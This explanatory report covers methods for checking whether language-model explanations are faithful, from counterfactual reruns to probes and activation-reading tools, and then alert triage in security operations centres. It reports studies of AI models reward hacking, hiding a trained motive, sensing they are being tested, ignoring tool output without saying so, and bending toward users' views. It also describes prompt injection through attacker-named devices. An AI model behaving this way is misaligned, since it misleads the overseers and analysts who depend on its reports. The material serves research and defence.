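The lack of transfer suggests that the models learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than to describe their decisions in general. That ability would still help with the night-shift colleague's comment, which resembles the training cues. A second identity check that counts towards "normal" is more like the cues on which training barely helped. Models that report planted hints when asked also sometimes report hints that aren't there, so the low false-alarm rate is probably as valuable as the higher detection rate.

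Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found the word in each input whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's answer, and trained the model to name that word as its explanation. They then tested whether removing the word the model named changed its answer. For a model with 13 billion parameters explaining its answers about short social media posts, it did so in 14% of cases before training and 25.5% afterwards. Results on some other tasks got worse. The training also made the model better at rewriting sentences to reverse its answer, which suggests that it learned more than how to format an explanation.

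Even the constructed explanations passed only about 30% of the time, because removing one word often isn't enough to change an answer, so a pass rate of 25.5% is better than it looks. The models were also old and the explanations only one word long, so we can't learn much from these experiments about how well the method would work on a current model's replies.

#### Self-consistency as a training goal

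Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose treating such methods as cases of one general goal. Developers usually train models on each question separately, while self-consistency concerns how a model's answers to different questions fit together. For a chain-of-thought, the test is to change the factor that the chain presents as decisive and run the model again. In slightly simplified notation:

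**φ = 1[the reasoning explains how the answer responds to the change] − 1**

The bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so φ is 0 for a consistent model and −1 for an inconsistent one. If the reasoning says that Lisbon was decisive, and the verdict changes to "normal" with the clerk's home city, φ is 0. If the verdict stays "suspicious", φ is −1. One way to train for this is to maximise

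**ordinary training objective + λ × average φ**

where a larger λ puts more weight on consistency. The ordinary objective is necessary because, as Pres and colleagues acknowledge, a model could avoid contradictions by becoming unhelpfully cautious. "Several factors contributed", for instance, predicts nothing, so no rerun could contradict it.

A model can become consistent by changing its explanations to match its behaviour or its behaviour to match its explanations, and Pres and colleagues want to use both methods. Changing the behaviour is risky for a login tool. A model that had always named the city but relied on the hour might start to rely on the city, which would make its explanations faithful but might also make it miss more intruders. The proposal is a position paper, and its test for chain-of-thought is a definition, not an experimental result.

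### Questioning people and questioning models

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the geneticist Simon Myers argue that people already know how to deal with black boxes. Nobody can inspect a colleague's roughly 100 billion neurons, yet people build trust by asking for reasons, posing what-if questions and checking whether the answers are consistent over time. People also often make up their reasons after the fact, without meaning to mislead. On this view, trust doesn't depend on taking the reasons at face value, and users could cross-examine an AI system in the same way.

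Chater and Myers concede that people share a cognitive architecture, which makes it safer to infer how someone else reached a decision. They also accept that a system could pass every check and still be deceptive, and that research on models' internals remains valuable.

Barez and colleagues replied that others can check a person's account against evidence. If the clerk claims to have been in Lisbon for work, the analyst can look for a hotel booking or call the clerk's manager. The clerk also remembers the trip and could lose a job for lying about it. The model's claim that the location was decisive is about a computation, and there is no comparable record or witness to check it against. Evidence about the trip can show whether the verdict was right, but not why the model reached it.

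This reply is stronger for claims about events than for claims about reasons. A booking confirms where the clerk was, but no document shows why a human colleague found the login suspicious. The model's reasons are easier to check, because the analyst can give it the same record with one detail changed and no memory of its first verdict, which is impossible with a colleague.

The comparison therefore supports rerunning the model more than talking to it. Chater and Myers suggest asking "What would you say if this assumption changed?", but in the same conversation this produces another statement that needs checking. Challenging the model can also mislead the analyst, since models tend to shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe. If the analyst objects and the model changes its verdict, it may only be agreeing with the analyst.

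### Choosing and running the changes

The result of a test depends on which changes the tester makes. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by 6 percentage points when the changed questions included additional facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the changed questions. A vendor could report a high score by testing only changes that are easy to predict. For the login tool, the useful changes are ones that occur in practice, such as a new laptop, a business trip or a late shift.

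Factors can also interact. As with erasure tests, changing one factor may make no difference if another is enough to produce the same answer. It is harder to notice when a factor matters only in combination with another. Suppose the model flags foreign logins only at night. Changing Lisbon to the home city then gives "normal", so the explanation that the location was decisive passes the test. But that explanation leaves out the hour, and the analyst will wrongly expect the model to catch an intruder who signs in from Lisbon in the afternoon.

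Models can also give different answers to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this instead of treating a single run as definitive. Suppose the model returns "suspicious" in 90% of runs with Lisbon and 45% with the home city. The location matters, yet a single rerun with the home city would still return "suspicious" almost half the time. Ten or twenty runs of each version would show the difference. Such variation limits how well any explanation can help people predict a model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues calculated that even someone who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would remove only 78% of the prediction errors. The model's explanations removed 36%, so randomness was not the main problem.

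Some decisions produce no single verdict to compare. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a news summary. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that a summary about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the summary's exact wording.

Finally, some inputs can't be changed realistically. If the analyst replaces "Lisbon" but leaves a Portuguese network address and time zone in the record, the login looks like someone faking their location, which is a good reason to call it suspicious. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that an earlier method of editing cases produced medically inconsistent patients, so they compared existing cases instead. A security team could search its archive for two logins that differ in location and little else, but unusual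 logins are less likely to have a close match.

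## Turning a model's internal activity into readable text

Rerunning the model on an edited login record reveals only the influences someone thought to test, and the model's own account of its reasons may be wrong. Researchers with access to the model's activations can also look for its reasons in those numbers, but it is hard to translate thousands of them into something a person can use without adding anything that isn't there.

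### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates whether they contain a particular concept. The simplest kind has one formula:

**p = σ(w · h + b)**

Here h is the activation vector at one position, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. To build a probe for "this login comes from abroad", a researcher would:

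1. Collect login records and label each one as foreign or domestic.
2. Run them through the model and save the activations from one layer.
3. Adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for the foreign logins and close to 0 for the others.
4. Check the probe on new records.

A probe that passes step 4 shows that the information is present, but not that the model used it. A model that processes the word "Lisbon" almost certainly represents a foreign city, even if its verdict doesn't depend on that. The probe may also have learned the wrong concept. If most of the foreign logins in step 1 happened at night, it could be detecting the hour. Researchers can test whether the model uses the concept by strengthening or weakening it in the activations and checking whether the verdict changes, as they did with the colour of the banana.

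Probes take very little compute to run, so they suit continuous monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Each probe gives only one number, for one question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts that a model is poised to put into words at a given point, so nobody has to choose a concept in advance. But a list containing "foreign", "night" and "attack" doesn't show how the three are related.

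### Asking questions about activations

*LatentQA* proposed training one language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using ordinary sentences. The training data comes from conversations in which the other model was given a hidden instruction about how to behave, such as to talk like a pirate. The model being trained receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the researchers know the right answer because they know the instruction.

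Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of training tasks. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the activations enter at the placeholders:

**new vector = placeholder vector + length of placeholder vector × (activation ÷ length of activation)**

If the placeholder vector has length 10 and the activation has length 200, the formula shrinks the activation to length 10 before adding it. This keeps the activation's direction but discards its original length. The oracle then writes an answer as any language model would.

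The researchers trained it on about a million examples of three kinds: the questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a film review is positive), and predicting the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. The prediction examples need no labels, so they can be made from any text.

#### Recovering a secret word

The most informative tests check whether the oracle can recover information that a model holds but leaves out of its output. In one, researchers used 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each altered to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. They ran each copy on prompts that didn't contain the word, passed the activations to the oracle and asked it for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Its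 training had not included activations from any altered copy.

In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". When asked for details such as that person's favourite food, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The open models themselves answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of what the models could say. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

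These results show that oracles can extract information that isn't in the text. But an oracle that is wrong four times in five is not much use for a single decision, especially as it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence. Methods that don't examine the model's internals are also strong competitors, and on one of three secret-keeping tasks, a simple prompting trick did better than the oracle.

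The question itself can also cause an oracle to give a wrong answer. When Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles, simple rewording shifted scores by up to 10%, and one oracle produced a confident but made-up reason for the model's behaviour. An analyst who asks "Did the hour of the login matter?" has already suggested an answer. To avoid this, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes having a model first describe the activation without reference to any question.

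### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question altogether. An autoencoder is a system that compresses something and then rebuilds it, and here the compressed form is text. Anthropic's version uses two further copies of the model under study:

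1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when this activation is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer next time.

The researchers measure success as

**variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)**

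If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the description explains 70% of the variance. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 60–80%.

This training works without anyone knowing what an activation means, but the reward does not depend on whether the text is readable. Some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested whether the descriptions carried information in a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

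#### What the descriptions revealed

When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", descriptions of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme it went on to use. To test the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they made this change strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, but it shows that the description had captured something that influenced the output.

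In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. A security team would want to know if its login tool similarly looked up a laptop in the inventory and then ignored the result.

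The researchers also looked for signs that Claude knew it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this method flagged 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding where Claude never voiced any suspicion, but less than 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations is important because, with 50 descriptions per response, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate per description would flag about 5% of responses.

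Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, and the measured rate fell or stayed the same in every one. This supports using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate how often Claude suspects it is being tested. In a blackmail scenario, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than Claude's own text did, apparently because the 50 tokens did not include the relevant passage.

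Finally, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, agents that could read the descriptions identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

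The test somewhat favoured the method. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had located the motive, and autoencoders for a later layer didn't reveal it. An auditor who doesn't already know the motive can't choose the layer this way. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, although they settled on the rules before grading all the runs.

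### Plausible text that the activations don't support

The descriptions are written by a language model, which can produce convincing text about almost anything. It might reconstruct the input from the activations and comment on that input. It might also add information about the subject from its training, or invent details. Any of these could look like insight into the reasoning of the model being described.

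#### Comparing with a model that sees only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, repeated a common test in which the describing model has to name facts such as the currency of the United States. Llama 3.1 8B with LatentQA training was right 64% of the time on average. The same model without that training, given only the original text and the question, also scored 64%. With a Mistral model, the text-only version scored 68% and the trained version 61%. These tests therefore can't show whether a method reads anything from a model beyond the text the model was given.

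In another experiment, Li and colleagues used facts that the describing model knew but the model under study didn't, and the descriptions often included those facts anyway. A description of the login verdict might likewise mention that attackers prefer to work at night, even if the tool's model hadn't considered it.

The secret-word test avoids much of this problem, because the word isn't in the text and general knowledge doesn't reveal it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models trained to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret at 14–27% of positions, although the autoencoders had been built for the original models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described the difference between such a model's activations and the original's,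 and recovered the word for most models. These results are good evidence that the descriptions can contain real information about a model's internals, but they don't show how much of a typical description is real information.

#### Checking each claim

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split descriptions into claims and had a judge model compare each with the source text. They tested the four autoencoders Anthropic has released for open models. The last column shows how often a judge could pick the text's true continuation from ten options after reading only the description.

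| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | Right continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

The descriptions are very informative but mostly wrong in their details. According to one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly showed that the text was about someone's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

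This can happen because a wrong name in the right kind of sentence still helps the reconstructor get close to the original activation, so the reward does little to discourage the error. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, invented claims and bad writing increased together as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Lek and colleagues propose a different reward that limits the increase but still doesn't directly reward true claims.

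The percentages in the table probably overstate the problem for claims about the model's reasoning. The judge compared each claim with the text, so a correct claim about a plan or secret word that the model hadn't written would count as unsupported. Claims like these are the most valuable, but they can't be checked against the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes rather than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, which were more often true in their tests. In the login example, repeated references to night-time would be worth investigating, but a single mention of a particular hacking group would not.

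#### Predicting the effect of an edit

A description of a model's internal activity can be true without explaining the model's decision. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that produce such descriptions help predict what a model will do when someone edits its prompt. They collected examples of odd behaviour from models' responses to real users. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

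Claude Opus 4.8 then had to estimate, from the original conversation, whether such an edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into labelled features. None of these improved its predictions. The result was similar for a second target model, and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the use of each tool didn't help either.

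The tools usually picked up both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. In the login case, the descriptions might mention Lisbon, the hour and an intrusion without indicating which detail led to the verdict.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of activation-based methods, because interventions can identify which internal representations pass an influence on to the output. But it found that reconstructing activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour better, which is a further reason not to rely on the autoencoder's reward as a measure of faithfulness.

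Karvonen, Ong and colleagues didn't let the predictor edit the prompt, since that would have revealed the answer. But the analyst can edit the record and run the model on it, which takes less work and is more reliable than interpreting a description. The descriptions seem more useful for finding something that nobody thought to test or that a model conceals.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

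For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

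One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also increasingly has to investigate real incidents, and often needs to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

According to Lindsey, the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Tools that translate activations into text seem better suited at present to monitoring than to explaining single decisions. A monitor can help by flagging a few conversations for closer inspection, even if many of its alarms are false, but an analyst reviewing one locked account needs a correct explanation of that decision.

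### Models built to be understood

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects explaining opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need the original. She recommends models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or point scores.

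A login score of this kind might give 2 points for an unknown device, 1 for a foreign city and 1 for a login at night, and subtract 2 if the user passed a second identity check. A score of 3 or more counts as suspicious. The clerk's login scores 4. The analyst can see without a separate explanation that changing the city alone would lower the score to 3, which is still suspicious, while passing a second identity check would lower it to 2.

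Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful fields, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. Her argument applies quite well to login records, which consist mostly of such fields. It is much weaker for tasks that require understanding free text, such as a colleague's comment or an intercepted message, where simple models perform far worse than language models.

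In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models themselves easier to understand. They trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This differs from the sparse attention described earlier, which limits which tokens can exchange information. For simple tasks, such as closing a piece of Python text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they removed every part the model didn't need and traced what was left. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

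These models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Leading commercial models are far larger, so nobody could currently build a competitive login tool this way.

Such drastic measures may not be necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can already understand most neurons in ordinary networks. He reports that routine improvements to an image model's design raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Even if he is right, understanding individual neurons is far from enough to explain a particular decision.

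### Who can use these tools

All tools that read activations require access to the model's internals, so neither the analyst nor the company that built the login tool could use them on Claude or GPT models without help from the models' developers.

| Tool | What the user needs | Who can use it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Model developers, and anyone who runs an open-weight model |
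| Jacobian lens | Activations and a lens fitted to the model | The same groups; a public demo covers one Qwen model |
| Activation oracle | Activations and an oracle trained for the model | The same groups; trained oracles and a demo are public |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and an autoencoder trained for the model | Anthropic for Claude; anyone for the four open models |
| Weight-sparse transformer | A specially trained small model | Researchers |
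| Rules or point score | Structured records | Any security team |

The public demos, such as the one for the improved lens described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, are good for learning how the tools work, but they don't cover a vendor's own model. A security team that runs an open-weight model could train a probe for a concept it cares about and apply it to every login. Describing every position would take far more computation, because a record of 200 tokens would produce about 100,000 tokens of description, most of it probably wrong in its details.

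An autoencoder also works only for the model it was trained on and closely related models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an autoencoder can usually be reused on lightly modified copies without new training, but a vendor that switched to a different model would have to train a new one. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took Anthropic a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

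## Analysts handling alerts in security operations centres

The analyst deciding whether to lock the payroll clerk's account would typically work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's networks and investigates alerts. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although software handled some of them automatically. Only 0.01% were related to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, where a detection rule worked correctly but the activity had an innocent explanation, such as a scheduled security scan.

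The alerts also missed things. Of the 11 successful attacks the researchers investigated from this period, four left no trace in the network alerts.

### What each mistake costs

In March 2023, hackers broke into Capita, a British outsourcing company, and stole the data of 6.6 million people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, later fined the company £14 million. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to quarantine the infected device, against a target of one hour. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO issues a 14 million fine for poor data security* adds that Capita's security operations centre often had one analyst per shift, and that the regulator thought isolating the device within four hours would probably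 have prevented the theft. Capita responded late rather than formally dismissing the alert, but both mistakes give an intruder time.

The harm done by a wrong escalation depends on the action that follows. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners about language models. One warned that a wrong escalation could block a business partner's domain or isolate a critical server. Another thought that locking an account by mistake was no great problem, because an administrator could unlock it the next day.

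If p is the probability that an alert is a real attack, escalating it is worthwhile when:

**p > cost of a wrong escalation ÷ (cost of a wrong escalation + cost of a missed attack)**

Suppose wrongly locking an account wastes 2 hours of work and missing an intruder wastes 2,000. The analyst should lock the account even if the chance of an attack is only about 0.1%. Most of the practitioners therefore preferred that language models raise false alarms rather than miss attacks. That makes sense for a single alert, but in an understaffed SOC every false alarm takes time away from other alerts.

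Practitioners rated overreliance highest of the five risks that Thurner and colleagues presented. One manager expected that after a model had worked well for a while, people would skip the review, then skip it "again and again".

### What analysts ask about

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over the ten months ending in March 2024. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. In roughly half, they asked what something did or meant, or asked for an explanation of it, and the most common subject was a computer command. Another 22% of queries were about writing or editing text.

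Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves. This may be true, but GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it often could not have reached an informed verdict and there was little point in asking for one. Analysts might ask different questions of a tool that can search the logs.

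An earlier deployment suggests that analysts care more about the alert than about the model. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues described a chart they had added to a working malware detector. It ranked the ten features that most influenced the detector's classification of a file. Eleven analysts had access to the chart, but they opened it for only two of the eight alerts they escalated. They had opened an older explanation tool for two of nine.

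These numbers are too small to show whether the chart helped, and it was in a separate program that some analysts hadn't learned to use. More generally, Nyre-Yu and colleagues explain that analysts had the suspicious file itself and data from several other tools, so working out why one detector had flagged the file was not the fastest way to reach a decision. The people who maintained the detector were more interested in why it flagged files. In a later case study, *More Questions than Answers?* (2024), similar charts were "lost in translation" for people with little AI expertise.

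Analysts may still need help identifying what caused an alarm, even when they judge it correctly. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases based on the SOC's own alarms. The analysts judged 83% of the cases correctly, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain the alarms well. An analyst who dismisses a harmless alert for the wrong reason may later dismiss a real attack for the same reason.

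### Four styles of explanation

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways for a security dashboard to explain its recommendations:

- Confidence: a bar showing how likely the verdict was to be right.
- Rationale: two or three sentences leading from an observation to a conclusion.
- Counterfactual: a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a threat list, sometimes with sliders for trying other values.
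- Hybrid: a confidence bar, with a rationale that the participant could open.

Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
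| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants made better decisions with the counterfactual style than with the rationale, but they took 4.5 seconds longer and had a much higher workload. Some of the less experienced participants accepted the rationales uncritically. The hybrid did best, which is odd because it combined the two styles that did worst on their own. Each percentage of correct decisions is based on only 96 judgements, so the hybrid's lead over the counterfactual is about four judgements and could easily be due to chance.

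Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. Trust is well calibrated when it is high where the tool is right and low where it is wrong. The study doesn't report how often the tool was wrong, or how often people accepted its right and wrong recommendations. Every condition included an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the styles was better than no explanation.

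Applying the results to language models raises a further problem. The recommendations came from a fixed template of rules, so a statement about what would have changed them was probably true. When a language model writes such a statement, the analyst has to run the changed record through the model to check whether it is true.

### Evidence that an analyst can check

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) tested a language model assistant on real alerts. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC for over a year and designed the assistant around the job. It searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the decision. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026.

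At first the assistant described its findings only in text. The findings were correct, but analysts were unwilling to rely on them, and one insisted on repeating every lookup. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. The model could not invent these screenshots because it could only produce text. Analysts used the assistant for three alerts in the four weeks before this change and for 105 afterwards. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the reports on those 105 alerts. Some of the increase may reflect analysts getting used to a new tool.

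The analysts reused the assistant's text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which looks suspicious but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The assistant lacked this information, which the analysts had, so an explanation of the model's reasoning could at best have shown that it was missing.

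Screenshots of the assistant's lookups can expose some errors but not others. In one report, the assistant named a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any lookup result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. In another, the alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background information, and the assistant looked up the malware and reported it as though it had been on the user's computer. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine but irrelevant, because nothing connected the malware to the computer.

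Banstola and colleagues take the first case as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. One caught error is weak evidence of that, especially because nobody independently checked whether the reports were accurate.

### Matching methods to needs

These studies suggest that an analyst needs the log lines behind a verdict, a list of what the tool did not check, and a quick way to test its claims. A warning when a report is unreliable would also help.

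| Need | Method | Present reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Log lines behind the verdict | Attribution confirmed by ablation | Fairly good, but can miss evidence that other lines duplicate |
| What the tool did not check | Record of its searches | High for the searches, but doesn't show which results the model used |
| Quick test of a claim | Re-running with a changed input | Good if repeated, but only for the changes someone tries |
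| Warning of an unreliable report | Probe on the model's activations | Depends on the error, and unproven for alerts |

The learned attention scores described earlier take little compute, so the tool could use them to choose a few log lines to ablate. But the researchers tested those scores on general text, so a vendor would have to compare them with ablations again on security logs.

Showing analysts which checks a tool missed requires ordinary record-keeping more than interpretability. For the Lisbon login, the record might show that the tool searched the device inventory but never looked up whether the user had passed a second identity check. The record should also list searches that returned nothing. In the university study, analysts had to fill such gaps by hand for 12 alerts. They also deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty from 26 reports before filing them, so later readers would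 not know about it.

Ablation can help here. If the tool retrieved the result of the identity check, and deleting that result doesn't change the output, the model may not have used it.

**Testing a claim.** If an assistant chooses its own searches, changing "Lisbon" and re-running it may also change what it searches for. The tool could instead keep the original search results, change one detail and have the model rewrite only the verdict. This shows more clearly whether that detail mattered. Repeating the whole investigation is a better test of the assistant, but the logs may have changed in the meantime. It also takes longer, and the three most frequent users of the university's assistant typically closed an alert in 8 to 21 minutes.

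Suppose that 10 in 1,000 reports contain an invented web address, close to the rate in the university study. A probe that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other reports would produce about 59 warnings, of which 9 would be correct. That could be worthwhile if each warning takes a few seconds to check. But a simple program could check for this particular error without access to the model's activations, by searching the alert and the lookup results for every address in the report.

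A probe would be more useful for errors that leave no such trace, such as a model disregarding a search result it had retrieved. Anthropic's descriptions of activations revealed a similar error when Claude ignored the output of a code tool, but that is a single example, not a tested way to detect such errors. Most SOCs also couldn't use a probe at present. Of the 25 practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed, 19 used commercial cloud models at work. The university ran open-weight models on its own hardware, so it could in principle have added a probe.

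### Text written by the attacker

An intruder who names a laptop "IT-approved loaner" to influence a language model's verdict is using a form of prompt injection. Intruders can do the same with file names and email subjects that appear in the logs. Many of the practitioners raised such attacks without being asked, and one said that no reliable defence exists yet, but these are experts' concerns rather than test results.

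An intruder could also manipulate the explanation. If the intruder names a laptop "IT-approved loaner", the model might return "normal" with the explanation that the laptop is an approved loan. That explanation could faithfully describe why the model reached its verdict, and attribution would correctly highlight the laptop's name. But an analyst who saw only the explanation might mistake the intruder's claim for the tool's own finding.

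The display should therefore show who could have written each piece of evidence, such as the user for a device name or the company for an inventory entry. The tool could also replace text that an outsider controls with neutral placeholders and rerun the model. If the verdict changes from "normal" to "suspicious", the analyst should look closely at that text. This won't always work, because the text may also contain real evidence. An email, for example, is hard to judge without its wording.

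Limiting what the tool can do reduces the damage a hidden instruction can cause. The university's assistant could search records but not change anything, so such an instruction might have distorted its report but could not have made it unlock an account.

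## Intelligence assessment and military decisions

Intelligence analysts can rarely resolve doubts about a verdict with a phone call, as an analyst reviewing a login can by calling the clerk. Suppose satellite images and intercepted messages show an armoured brigade moving towards a border, and a language model concludes from the reports that the brigade is preparing to attack. The movement could also be an exercise. The government may have to respond within days, and if its response deters an attack, nobody may ever learn whether the model's conclusion was right.

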